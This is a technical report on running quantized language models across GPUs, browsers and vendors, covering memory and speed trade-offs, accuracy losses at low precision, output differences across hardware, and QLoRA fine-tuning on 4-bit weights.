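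If a GPU has its own memory, the weights must be copied into it. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes LlamaWeb, an extension that lets llama.cpp use the GPU in a web browser. LlamaWeb passes the weights from disk to the GPU through four buffers of 1 MB each, so main memory never has to hold the whole model. In four tests with a model of a billion weights, it used about 30% less memory than two other browser programs, partly because those programs make temporary copies during loading.

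The program next works out the sequence of operations for the model's architecture and passes it to a backend, a set of kernels and supporting code for one kind of hardware. llama.cpp's backends all take the same GGUF file. They include CUDA for NVIDIA GPUs, HIP for AMD GPUs, Metal for Apple GPUs, SYCL for Intel GPUs, and Vulkan, which works with several vendors' chips.

Some backends rearrange the weights as they load them, so that neighboring arithmetic units can read neighboring bytes. llama.cpp once had extra versions of Q4_0 that stored the weights in the best order for certain Arm processors. The GGUF specification now lists these versions as removed, and llama.cpp instead reorders an ordinary Q4_0 file when loading it. This makes the program more complicated, but users no longer need a different file for each processor.

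LlamaWeb also has to compile its kernels for the GPU it runs on, which takes one to five seconds the first time the model runs. The GPU then processes the whole prompt in one pass (prefill) and generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). On an Apple M3 chip running a 4-bit Llama model with one billion weights, multiplying by the weight matrices took about 93% of prefill time and 90% of decoding time, so the speed of a port to new hardware depends mostly on its multiplication kernels.

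### Splitting a model across devices

If a model is too large for one GPU, the operator can split it across several. Each GPU can hold a group of consecutive layers, so that a token passes through the GPUs in turn, or a piece of every matrix, so that all the GPUs work on the same layer at once.

Splitting a model by layers needs little communication between GPUs. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 KB at 16 bits, which even a slow connection can carry. But with a single user, only one GPU works at a time, so extra GPUs add memory without adding speed. Splitting the matrices lets all the GPUs read their shares of the weights simultaneously, but they usually have to combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times per token in this 80-layer model. If each exchange took 10 microseconds over a fast link inside a server, the exchanges would take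 1.6 milliseconds per token. At 200 microseconds each over a slower network, they would take 32 milliseconds, longer than the 27 milliseconds a single MI300X needs to read all the weights at 16 bits.

A safetensors header gives the position of every matrix in the file, so each GPU's program can read just the part it needs. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds. The operator can also change how the model is split across GPUs without making a new copy of the weights.

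A trillion-weight model at 4.5 bits shows how tight the space can be:

1,000 billion × 4.5 / 8 = 562.5 GB

8 × 80 GB − 562.5 GB = 77.5 GB

The eight GPUs of a standard server thus have about 77 GB left for everything else, or less than 10 GB each. If the model had 61 equal layers, some GPUs would have to hold eight of them, about 74 GB, and would have only 6 GB left. If the model's key-value cache were as large as that of the 70-billion-weight Llama, one text of 128,000 tokens would take 42.9 GB and a second would not fit, though some newer architectures need much less cache memory. If the file averaged 4.89 bits per weight, as Q4_K_M does in Llama 3.1 8B, only 29 GB would remain across all eight GPUs.

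Home users can split a model between a GPU and the computer's main memory. A 39 GB file does not fit on a 32 GB RTX 5090, but llama.cpp can put 30 GB on the card and leave 9 GB in main memory for the CPU to process. If main memory delivers 90 GB/s, which is typical for a desktop computer, reading those 9 GB takes 100 milliseconds per token. The card has a bandwidth of about 1.8 TB/s and reads its 30 GB in 17 milliseconds. The total of 117 milliseconds per token gives eight or nine tokens per second, which is slow but fast enough to read along with.

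### Native formats and emulation

The simplest way to use 4-bit weights on a chip without 4-bit arithmetic is to convert each matrix to 16 bits and then multiply. This is wasteful during decoding because the chip reads 4.5 bits per weight, writes 16 and reads those 16 back. The total, 36.5 bits, is more than twice the memory traffic of an unquantized model. Gao's CubicQuant avoids this. NVIDIA's matrix units cannot multiply its codes directly, so its kernel unpacks a small tile of the matrix, uses it immediately and discards it. The chip then reads only the compressed weights from memory.

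LlamaWeb does the same, but uses a different method for each phase. During prefill, a group of arithmetic units unpacks a tile of weights into fast memory they share and uses it for many prompt tokens. During decoding, each weight applies to only one token, so the kernel unpacks it straight into the registers of the unit that uses it.

Unpacking weights in software like this is a form of emulation. A chip with native support can do arithmetic directly in the stored format. NVIDIA introduced native support for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, with the generation that includes the H100 and L4, and native 4-bit floating-point arithmetic with the generation that includes the B200 and RTX 5090. The older A100 has neither, but it can run a 4-bit model by converting the weights to 16-bit numbers inside the kernel. It saves as much memory as a newer chip and may still generate text faster than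 with 16-bit weights, but it doesn't get the extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic.

Emulating a format also requires someone to have written the code for it. LlamaWeb can emulate MXFP4, the joint industry format, which lets it run OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, but it cannot yet emulate NVIDIA's NVFP4. Transformers.js, another browser program, has no 1-bit kernels for the GPU and expands 1-bit weights to 2 bits when it runs them, which loses part of the memory saving.

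Even a simple layout can be awkward to read in some programming languages. WebGPU, the standard through which web pages use a GPU, has no 8-bit or 16-bit integers, so LlamaWeb has to read every quantized file as a series of 32-bit words. A Q4_0 block fills four and a half words, so every second block starts in the middle of a word.

### How far portability reaches

A report that a model "runs" on a chip can mean that the file loads, that the model runs at a useful speed, or that it gives the same outputs as on other hardware. Each claim needs its own evidence. Levine and colleagues ran the same 4-bit file in two browsers on an Apple M3. It loaded in both, but Chrome produced about 52 tokens per second and Firefox about one, which few people would accept. Output can also be wrong regardless of speed. An early multiplication kernel that summed its results in 16 bits made some models write incoherent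 text on Apple's chips until the team switched to 32 bits.

For loading, the evidence beyond NVIDIA is good. Levine and colleagues tried ten models on sixteen GPUs from eight vendors, all from within a browser. They sorted the GPUs into three groups by measured speed:

| Group | GPUs | Models that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | NVIDIA RTX 5080, RTX 5070 and a 40-series card; AMD RX 7900 XT; Intel Arc B580; Apple M4 and M3 | All ten |
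| Middle | Intel Iris Xe; Apple M2; Qualcomm Snapdragon X Elite; Samsung Galaxy S24 | All ten |
| Slow | iPhone 17 Pro Max and iPhone 15; Qualcomm Adreno; Arm Mali; Imagination PowerVR | The four smallest |

In the fast group, the smaller models generated more than 100 tokens per second and the largest about 30. The slow group generated between 4 and 17, and the upper end of that range is faster than most people read. Memory limits kept the larger models off the slow devices. Safari on an iPhone allows a browser tab less than 500 MB, and on two of the Android GPUs some models ran with an empty key-value cache but crashed when the cache already held 2,048 tokens.

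All ten models were small, though, with files ranging from 0.23 GB to 3.1 GB. Each test used a single GPU, and Levine and colleagues list support for mixture-of-experts models, the design of the largest open-weight releases, as future work. Their results make it likely that a small quantized model will run on almost any recent GPU with enough memory, but they are not evidence that a trillion-weight model would move as easily to eight AMD or Huawei chips, where the links between the chips also matter.

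Outside the browser, a vendor's own backend is usually faster than WebGPU, but by very different margins. Levine and colleagues compared them on the billion-weight Llama:

| GPU | Vendor's backend | Speed compared with WebGPU |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 5080 | CUDA | Up to 10 times as fast in prefill and 2.5 times in decoding |
| Apple M4 Pro | Metal | More than twice as fast in prefill, about 50% faster in decoding |
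| AMD RX 7900 XT | HIP | Faster in every test |
| Intel Arc B580 | SYCL | Slower at 16 bits: WebGPU led by 23% in prefill and 10% in decoding |

The Intel result required turning off WebGPU's safety checks, which are mandatory in browsers. On the AMD card, Vulkan decoded the 4-bit model 38% faster than AMD's own HIP. A vendor's software is not always the best for its chips, and outside developers can sometimes make up for its weaknesses. NVIDIA's large lead probably comes from kernels that make good use of its GPUs' matrix units and other special features.

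Writing a backend takes a lot of work, but the result is reusable. The WebGPU backend has nearly 20,000 lines of code and covers 72 operations and 23 number formats. In May 2026 Hugging Face hosted 177,691 GGUF models, and although many are too large or too old for a browser, nobody had to convert the rest one by one. When a new 1-bit format appeared, the team added a routine to unpack it and did not change the surrounding multiplication code. For access control, this means that a missing kernel is a weak barrier, because once one capable group writes and publishes the kernel, every owner of that chip can use every compatible file.

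llama.cpp also has backends for Huawei's Ascend chips and for the GPUs of Moore Threads, another Chinese company, which matters where export rules restrict NVIDIA's sales. Their existence means that programmers have written kernels for these chips. How many formats the kernels handle, and how quickly, is a separate question, and Levine and colleagues tested neither company's hardware.

CubicQuant illustrates this difference between code and measurement. Gao compiled its kernels for six NVIDIA targets: the data-center and consumer versions of Ampere, Ada, Hopper, and the data-center and consumer versions of Blackwell. He checked that the compiled code was native to each, but measured speed on only one chip, a Hopper-generation H200. He labels the other five targets "not measured", so there is evidence that the program can be built for them but none about its speed.

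### The same file at different speeds

Quantization reliably saves memory, but its effect on speed depends on the chip. In LlamaWeb, going from 16 to 8 bits made decoding 20% faster on the fast GPUs and 53% faster on the middle group. Going further to Q4_K_M added only 8% on the middle group, and then going to Q2_K made decoding 17% slower, because unpacking the smaller codes took more time than the chip saved by reading less data. In prefill, where arithmetic matters more than memory, the middle group was nearly twice as fast with 16-bit weights as with Q4_K_M.

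The most careful comparison of identical files comes from robotics. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) tested models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. It timed byte-identical files on three NVIDIA products: two data-center cards, the H100 and the cheaper L4, and the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots. Two of the models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, ran with real 4-bit weights. The test used two kinds of standard kernel. One expands the weights to 16 bits before multiplying. The other multiplies 8-bit whole numbers, so it also has to round the model's intermediate results.

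The 4-bit versions ran faster than the 16-bit originals only on the L4 with 8-bit kernels, by 4 to 7% for π0.5 and 9 to 14% for OpenVLA-OFT. With the other kernels, they ran 11 to 25% slower than the originals on the L4. On the Thor, the 8-bit kernels were the slowest, taking up to 1.9 times as long as at 16 bits. Every quantized version was also slower on the H100. Memory use fell to between a half and a third of the original on all three devices.

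Bukhari and colleagues suggest that memory bandwidth explains the L4's advantage. An H100 can perform about 214 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an L4, whose memory is much slower, about 403. In their software, π0.5 needs about 350 operations for each byte it reads while processing its prompt. At that ratio, arithmetic limits the H100's speed, so reading less data doesn't help, while the L4 has to wait for memory, and smaller weights shorten the wait. They call this explanation plausible but have not confirmed it with detailed timings on the L4. It also doesn't account for the OpenVLA-OFT result, which they attribute to efficient 8-bit kernels.

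These results do not apply directly to chatbots. π0.5 processes a prompt of 968 tokens in one pass and then computes a short series of movements, while a chatbot spends most of its time decoding, where smaller weights help more. Unquantized parts also took up most of π0.5's running time. Even if the quantized layers had taken no time, the official version would have run only 1.09 times as fast on the H100.

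The choice of software affected speed more than most of the quantization methods did. The same 16-bit π0.5 on the H100 took 47, 81 or 99 milliseconds per call, depending on the program. Bukhari and colleagues also made a 4-bit file of only 2.40 GB, but only their own experimental kernel could read it, and a call took 453 milliseconds, compared with 67 for the same program at 16 bits. When they stored the same 4-bit weights in a format that the standard kernels support, the file grew to 2.70 GB and the time fell to between 74 and 84 milliseconds.

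## Laboratory comparisons of the same model across precisions and GPUs

A quantized copy that loads and runs fast enough is useful only if its answers are still good. To measure how much quality is lost, researchers give the original and the copy the same questions and change only the precision. In related experiments, they keep the weights fixed and change the GPU, which usually changes the text the model produces.

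### Accuracy on short answers

Multiple-choice tests show little loss down to about three bits. Helcig and colleagues gave six tests of knowledge and common sense to versions of three models, the largest a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. These are the average percentages of correct answers after GPTQ with their own set of allowed values:

| Version | Bits per weight, with scales | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
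|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 68.5 |
| 4-bit | 4.5 | 63.7 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| 3-bit | 3.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 68.1 |
| 2-bit | 2.5 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 64.3 |

Random guessing would score about 35% on these tests, so the 2-bit versions' losses are larger than they look from the raw scores. Qwen3-8B drops from 29 points above guessing to 22, a loss of about a quarter.

A multiple-choice score changes only if the model picks a different option. KL divergence registers smaller changes because it compares the probabilities themselves:

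KL = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the original's probability that the next token is v, q(v) is the copy's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Researchers average the result over many positions in a text. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. If the original assigns 60% and 40% to two tokens and the copy assigns 50% to each, it is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or 0.020. The 4-bit versions in the table averaged 0.014 to 0.020, the 3-bit versions 0.047 to 0.081, and the 2-bit versions 0.21 to 0.51.

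### Long reasoning and long documents

Reasoning models write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so small errors have more chance to accumulate than in a multiple-choice test. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, covers reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It reports that versions with 4-bit weights, or with both weights and intermediate results in 8 bits, could match the originals. At lower precisions, the risk of losing accuracy was considerable.

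*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives figures for one model on five tests, again in percentages of correct answers:

| Test | BF16 | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| AIME (a mathematics contest) | 45.6 | 45.6 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
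| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.0 | 58.1 | 47.5 | 41.9 | 48.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 37.7 | 38.4 | 36.2 | 27.2 | 26.9 |

The eight-point gain of 4-bit GPTQ on GPQA is probably due to chance, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little here. The 3-bit losses on AIME and LiveCodeBench are much larger and occur with both methods. A 3-bit copy can therefore score nearly as well as the original on school problems but lose a third of its score on contest problems.

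The 3-bit versions also wrote answers about 22% longer on average, although *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* found no such increase. A penalty that shortened these answers by 12 to 13% left average accuracy the same or slightly higher.

*Right On Q* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses on hard problems. Quantization-aware training often uses ready-made answers, so the model learns to predict the next token of a correct solution but is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. *Right On Q* instead trains the quantized model on answers that model generated. At two and three bits, this helped most on AIME and LiveCodeBench, where answers are longest. A 2-bit model with 4 billion weights trained this way scored higher on average than every 2-bit version of an 8-billion-weight model made with a competing method. Some of the loss at two bits therefore comes from the method rather than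 the number of bits, but recovering it takes further training.

Other experiments found losses at four bits. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a 4-bit GPTQ version of the reasoning model L1 did so much worse on law-school admission questions, AIME and GPQA that the researchers continued with only 8-bit versions. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) reports average declines of 7% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH across several low-bit methods, with smaller models losing more. Differences in model size and quantization quality may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Many models lose no performance at four bits when quantized with a good method, but this is not true of every 4-bit file.

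*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) compares five quantization methods on five models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The 8-bit versions largely kept their accuracy at every input length. The 4-bit versions tended to get less accurate as the input grew, and their losses were larger when the input was not in English.

### Agents and robots

An agent is a model that works in steps, calling tools such as a code interpreter and using the results to decide what to do next. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared 4-bit agents with their 16-bit originals in ten combinations of model and task type, and detected no change in the final score in any of them. In seven, the results ruled out a difference of more than 7.5 points. In the most informative comparison, the 4-bit agent did worse on 33 tasks, better on 26 and equally well on 55. The paper nevertheless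 argues that the final score hides damage, because an agent can make mistakes along the way and still finish the task.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) supports that argument with two coding agents, Qwen-2.5-Coder and Devstral-Small. With 4-bit weights, the agents could keep the same final accuracy but take different routes to a solution, use tools differently and fail in different ways. The effect of quantization also depends on the task. According to a summary in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization reduced performance in planning workflows and using tools by 1 to 3%, but reduced accuracy in real-world applications by 10 to 15%.

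Two bits per weight seem too few for agents. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tests three models on tool use in Polish. For a model with 7 billion weights, the differences in success rate between eight bits and three were within the noise, but the rate fell sharply at two bits. Giving this model one chance to correct a malformed step raised its success rate at eight bits from 45% to 57%, so the software around a model can matter more than the choice between eight bits and three.

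Bukhari and colleagues found that easy tests can miss losses in quantized robot models. On standard tasks, 4-bit and 8-bit versions of π0.5 made with general methods succeeded 96.7 to 97.6% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the original. The researchers then changed the camera angle, the lighting, the robot's starting position and other conditions. Some versions of the four models they tested had shown no significant loss on the standard tasks but now lost 1.5 to 4.3 points. Most of these versions were made with methods designed for robots, while plain rounding did as well as GPTQ and AWQ. At three bits, one of the robot-specific methods cut π0.5's success rate by 2.5 points overall, but by 6.8 points, from 93.8% to 87.0%, on the longest tasks, which take up to 520 steps.

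A quantized model can also fail abruptly. During one group of tasks, the program running an AWQ version of π0.5 crashed when a single camera image produced an intermediate value above 65,504, the largest number FP16 can hold. The model succeeded in 97.7% of the 432 episodes that ran, but counting the remaining episodes as failures lowered its success rate to 84.4%.

None of these experiments involved a closed frontier model, because outside researchers don't have the weights. Two opposing trends make it hard to extrapolate to one. Larger models tend to lose less, so a frontier model may tolerate four bits better than a small one. But losses grew with the length of the task, and people use frontier models for much longer tasks than these. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking work well at four bits, but their developers prepared them for it. A closed model might lose more of its abilities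 if someone stole its weights and quantized them.

### Why the order of addition matters

Accuracy is an average over many answers. A stricter question is whether two machines with the same weights write the same text, and they often do not, because computers round after every addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart:

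(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to more than half a step, so the sum rounds up. In the second, each is less than half a step, so it is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 1. FP32 gives the same sum in both orders here, but the order changes the last bit of the FP32 sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

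A model's output depends on sums of thousands of products. A GPU divides each sum among many arithmetic units and then combines the partial results. The way it divides and combines them depends on the chip, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on an NVIDIA A100, an L40S and an H100. The search chose the same settings on all three chips for only three of nine matrix shapes. The matrix units of successive NVIDIA generations also round differently internally, in ways NVIDIA has not officially documented.

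### How one token changes the rest of a text

The usual way to remove randomness from a model is greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token. Yuan and colleagues show where two BF16 runs of the same model on the same question diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the answer continued with "know". In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the answer continued with "have". After that, the two runs were continuing different text, so their probabilities differed by far more than rounding error.

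Cooper and colleagues measured how often this should happen. They define the margin as the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities:

margin = ln(p₁ / p₂)

The median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so at a typical token the first choice was at least fifty times as probable as the second. But about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1, meaning the first choice was at most about 10% more probable than the second. Running the model in BF16 on a different GPU shifted the margin by a median of 0.063, enough to reverse many of these close choices.

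For small values of x, the share of tokens with a margin below x is roughly ρx, where ρ lies between 0.06 and 0.17. Only a shift toward the second choice can reverse the order, which gives these estimates for one token and for a text of L tokens:

chance that a token changes ≈ ½ × ρ × shift

chance that the text changes = 1 − (1 − chance per token)^L

With ρ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.063, about three tokens in a thousand change, which alters 61% of 300-token texts and 96% of 1,000-token texts. If the GPUs compute in FP32, the median shift falls to 0.000036 or less, and only about 0.2% of 1,000-token texts change. By this formula, extra precision makes differences rarer but does not rule them out. Cooper and colleagues used a fuller version of the calculation, which typically gave estimates about one and a half times the rates they measured.

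### Changing the GPU, the format or the kernel

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 to 8 billion weights in twelve set-ups: on A100s or L40S cards, with two or four GPUs, and in batches of 8, 16 or 32. All used greedy decoding. The table gives the standard deviation across the twelve set-ups on the 30 problems of AIME 2024:

| Model | Score in BF16 (points) | Score in FP16 (points) | Score in FP32 (points) | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
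|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 |

The first two are reasoning models, whose long answers give more opportunities for a close choice. The nine-point deviation amounts to fewer than three problems, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only 1.0 points in BF16, although more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

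The model's average ability therefore hardly depends on the machine, even though individual answers do. When Yuan and colleagues used random sampling and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the standard deviation between six set-ups stayed below 0.9 points for all four models. The variation in individual answers also limits the accuracy comparisons, because a single run of AIME isn't enough to reliably detect a drop of a few points from quantization.

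Cooper and colleagues compared three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on an A100, an L40S and an H100. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each test produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. Storing the weights in 16 bits but computing in FP32, a method that Yuan and colleagues introduced, cut this to at most 0.51%. Cooper and colleagues then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on every chip, which made the matrix multiplications identical to the last bit. Only one problem across all the tests still produced different text, because of an ordinary kernel elsewhere in the program, and its final answer was the same. All three GPUs came from NVIDIA, and nobody has yet shown that the method works across vendors.

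Some apparent hardware effects have other causes. The standard prompt for one of the models, Llama 3.2, includes the current date. When the runs extended past midnight, up to 38% of the problems seemed to diverge between GPUs only because the prompts had different dates.

Changing the number format on a single GPU has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights in BF16 and FP16, and the two formats produced different text for 49 to 100% of prompts. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, about half of the differing answers first diverged at a token where the top two choices were exactly tied in BF16. Recomputing only the last layer in FP32 for the roughly 1% of tokens with the closest choices made 22 to 36% more of the prompts agree on one type of GPU. This stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or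 more.

The same quantized file can produce different text on the same GPU if the kernel changes. Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, ran 8-bit models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights on an RTX 4090 and replaced one standard kernel for 8-bit multiplication with another. In the largest comparison, none of the 64 texts matched between the two kernels. In repeated runs with the smaller model, each kernel reproduced its own output exactly.

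The difference must arise after the addition, when the kernel multiplies the total by one scale for the weights and another for the inputs, then rounds the result to BF16. The two kernels' results never differed by more than one BF16 step. The order of addition cannot be the cause, because these kernels add whole numbers, and those sums are exact unless they become too large for the format. The largest possible product in Chen's models is 16,256, and a 32-bit total can hold more than 132,000 such products, over ten times as many as any layer adds.

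Chen tested this explanation by rounding the weight scales to powers of two, so that multiplying by them causes no rounding error. With the same inputs, the two kernels then gave identical results in all 448 layers of the two models, and the full texts he compared also matched. The test shows that a difference too small to matter in any single layer is enough to change every text, though he tested only one card and one pair of kernels. He does not recommend rounding the scales this way for everyday use.

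### Different text and different files, similar use

Changing the format can alter a model's text without changing whether its answer is correct. Du and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write programs in both formats. Only 26% of the programs were identical, but in 98% of cases both versions passed the tests or both failed. The model solves about half of these problems, so chance alone would produce agreement in about half of cases. On school word problems, however, the same model's answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse in 19% of cases, which can happen even when the two copies are equally accurate on average.

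Bukhari and colleagues ran byte-identical robot models on an H100, an L4 and a Jetson AGX Thor, which had run the files at very different speeds. Episodes had the same outcome, success or failure, on different machines 90 to 99% of the time. Two unrelated models that each succeed 97% of the time would agree in about 94% of episodes by chance, so this agreement is only weak evidence that the models behave the same way on each machine. It does rule out a large difference in ability between GPUs.

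Quantized files can also differ without any noticeable effect. Helcig and colleagues quantized Qwen3-8B to three bits with GPTQ on an H200, then repeated the process with the same code and inputs on other GPUs. On both an L40S and an RTX A6000, 42% of the stored weights differed from those produced on the H200. Changing how many columns the program handles at a time on the H200, which only reorders the additions, changed 41%. Repeating a run on the same type of GPU produced an identical file, even a week later.

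This many weights change because GPTQ adjusts the weights it has yet to round to compensate for each rounding error. Suppose two weights of 0.35 have inputs that are almost always equal, and the nearest allowed values are 0.3 and 0.4. A tiny difference can decide which of these the first weight rounds to, and GPTQ then compensates by giving the second weight the other value. Both stored weights change as a result, but their sum is 0.7 either way, so the layer's output is almost the same.

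The quality measurements are consistent with this. In three of the four runs, the KL divergence from the original was between 0.0618 and 0.0629. The L40S run's divergence was about 5% higher than the first H200 run's, but a single passage of the test text accounted for the whole increase, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Helcig and colleagues scored the same weights on three types of GPU, the divergence changed by less than 0.5%. They made this comparison for only one model and one setting. Plain rounding, which does not pass errors along, should be much less sensitive.

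A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing any byte of the file changes the hash, so a hash can confirm that two files are identical. But two people who quantize the same public model with the same program and settings on different GPUs can get files that work equally well and have different hashes.

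## Experiments in fine-tuning quantized models

The comparisons so far used quantized models without training them further. Changing a model's behavior requires further training, which adds up very small corrections that coarse number formats record poorly. If people could run a 4-bit copy but not train it, a developer who released only that copy would keep some control over later versions. Researchers found a way around this problem in 2023, and others have since applied it to models that developers released mainly in 4-bit form.

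### Why training cannot change the codes directly

Suppose a weight has the code 3 and its block has a scale of 0.1, so its value is 0.3. Training computes a correction of 0.001. The allowed value nearest to 0.301 is 0.3, so the code stays at 3. The next correction starts from 0.3 again, so corrections this small never add up.

Quantization-aware training lets small updates add up in a high-precision copy of the weights, but for 70 billion weights that copy takes 280 GB. Rounding at random can also preserve small updates on average. If weights are stored in steps of 0.1, for example, 0.301 would become 0.4 one time in a hundred and 0.3 the other 99 times. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) combines this stochastic rounding with other techniques to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with 4-bit arithmetic. The final prediction error on new text was 3.335, compared with 3.328 in BF16. The main techniques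 come from NVIDIA's 4-bit training, which keeps a full copy of the weights in FP32. They make training faster but don't reduce its memory use enough to fit on a small GPU.

### Small adapters on frozen weights

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each matrix, called an adapter. The adapter consists of two thin matrices, A and B, whose product has the same shape as the original matrix W. The layer then computes

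y = Wx + s × B(Ax)

where x is the input and s a fixed factor. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows of 8,192 numbers and B has 8,192 rows of 16, which makes 262,144 trainable weights, or 0.4% as many. In return, every change to W has to be a combination of only sixteen patterns. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

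Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, showed that W can stay in four bits throughout. Whenever the program needs a layer, it dequantizes the layer's NF4 codes to a BF16 matrix Ŵ and multiplies by it. If g stands for how the model's error changes with the layer's output y, training needs three quantities:

correction signal for B = s × g(Ax)ᵀ

correction signal for A = s × (Bᵀg)xᵀ

signal passed to the layer before = (Ŵ + s × BA)ᵀg

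Only the last of these involves the quantized weights, and the program reads them without changing them. All the corrections go into A and B, which hold BF16 numbers that are usually small. Near 0.001, neighboring BF16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so A and B can store much smaller corrections than a 4-bit weight can.

### How much memory this saves

Full training with Adam, the usual method, takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the BF16 weight, two for its correction signal, four for the FP32 copy and eight for two running averages that determine the size of each correction. LoRA needs all this only for the adapters. Rank-16 adapters on every large matrix in the 80 layers of the 70-billion-weight Llama have 207 million weights. The totals, before intermediate results, are:

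| Method | Original weights | Adapters | Total | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 1,120 GB | none | 1,120 GB | 14 |
| LoRA on 16-bit weights | 140 GB | 3.3 GB | 143 GB | 2 |
| QLoRA at 4.5 bits | 39 GB | 3.3 GB | 43 GB | 1 |

During fine-tuning, intermediate results can take up more memory than the adapters. Dettmers and colleagues report that a model with 7 billion weights, trained on one text at a time, uses 567 MB for intermediate results, 26 MB for the adapters and 5,048 MB for the 4-bit weights. Discarding most intermediate results and recomputing them when needed cut their memory use to 18 MB.

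In 2023, quantization allowed one 48 GB GPU to fine-tune the largest version of the first Llama, which has 65 billion weights. Ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning would have needed more than 780 GB of memory. The run took 24 hours, and a 33-billion-weight version took less than 12 hours on a 24 GB gaming card. Training on a set of about 9,000 examples produced a better chatbot than training on another set of 450,000.

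### Accuracy compared with 16-bit fine-tuning

To test whether the 4-bit base makes fine-tuning less effective, Dettmers and colleagues trained adapters on the same data over 16-bit and 4-bit weights. These are percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, after training on the instruction dataset FLAN v2:

| Llama size | Before fine-tuning | 16-bit base | NF4 base | Plain 4-bit floating-point base |
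|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 35.1 | 45.6 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| 13 billion | 46.9 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| 33 billion | 57.8 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 58.5 |
| 65 billion | 63.4 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 63.3 |

Across these runs and a second set on other data, the models averaged 53.1% with NF4 and 53.0% with 16 bits, while those with plain 4-bit floating-point numbers scored almost a point lower. The 7-billion-weight row is the most informative because training improved that model most. Its NF4 version achieved about nine-tenths of the 16-bit version's gain. At 65 billion weights, fine-tuning hardly changed the score, so the close match there is weak evidence of how well the model learned.

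On T5, an older model family, QLoRA, which trains adapters on 4-bit weights, scored within about a point of full 16-bit training at sizes from 80 million to 3 billion weights. At 11 billion weights, full training scored 62.0, adapters on 16-bit weights 60.7, and adapters on 4-bit (NF4) weights 60.9, so the small shortfall came from the adapters, not quantization. Dettmers and colleagues lacked the resources for full training at 33 and 65 billion weights, and they say they did not establish that QLoRA matches it at those sizes.

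### What current tools can do

Commercial software now supports fine-tuning on 4-bit weights. Red Hat (2026) added QLoRA to its training package and says that a 24 GB GPU is enough to fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights. Unsloth, which makes a widely available fine-tuning program, says QLoRA needs 14 GB of memory for gpt-oss-20b and 65 GB for gpt-oss-120b. Training adapters on a 16-bit version of gpt-oss-20b takes 44 GB.

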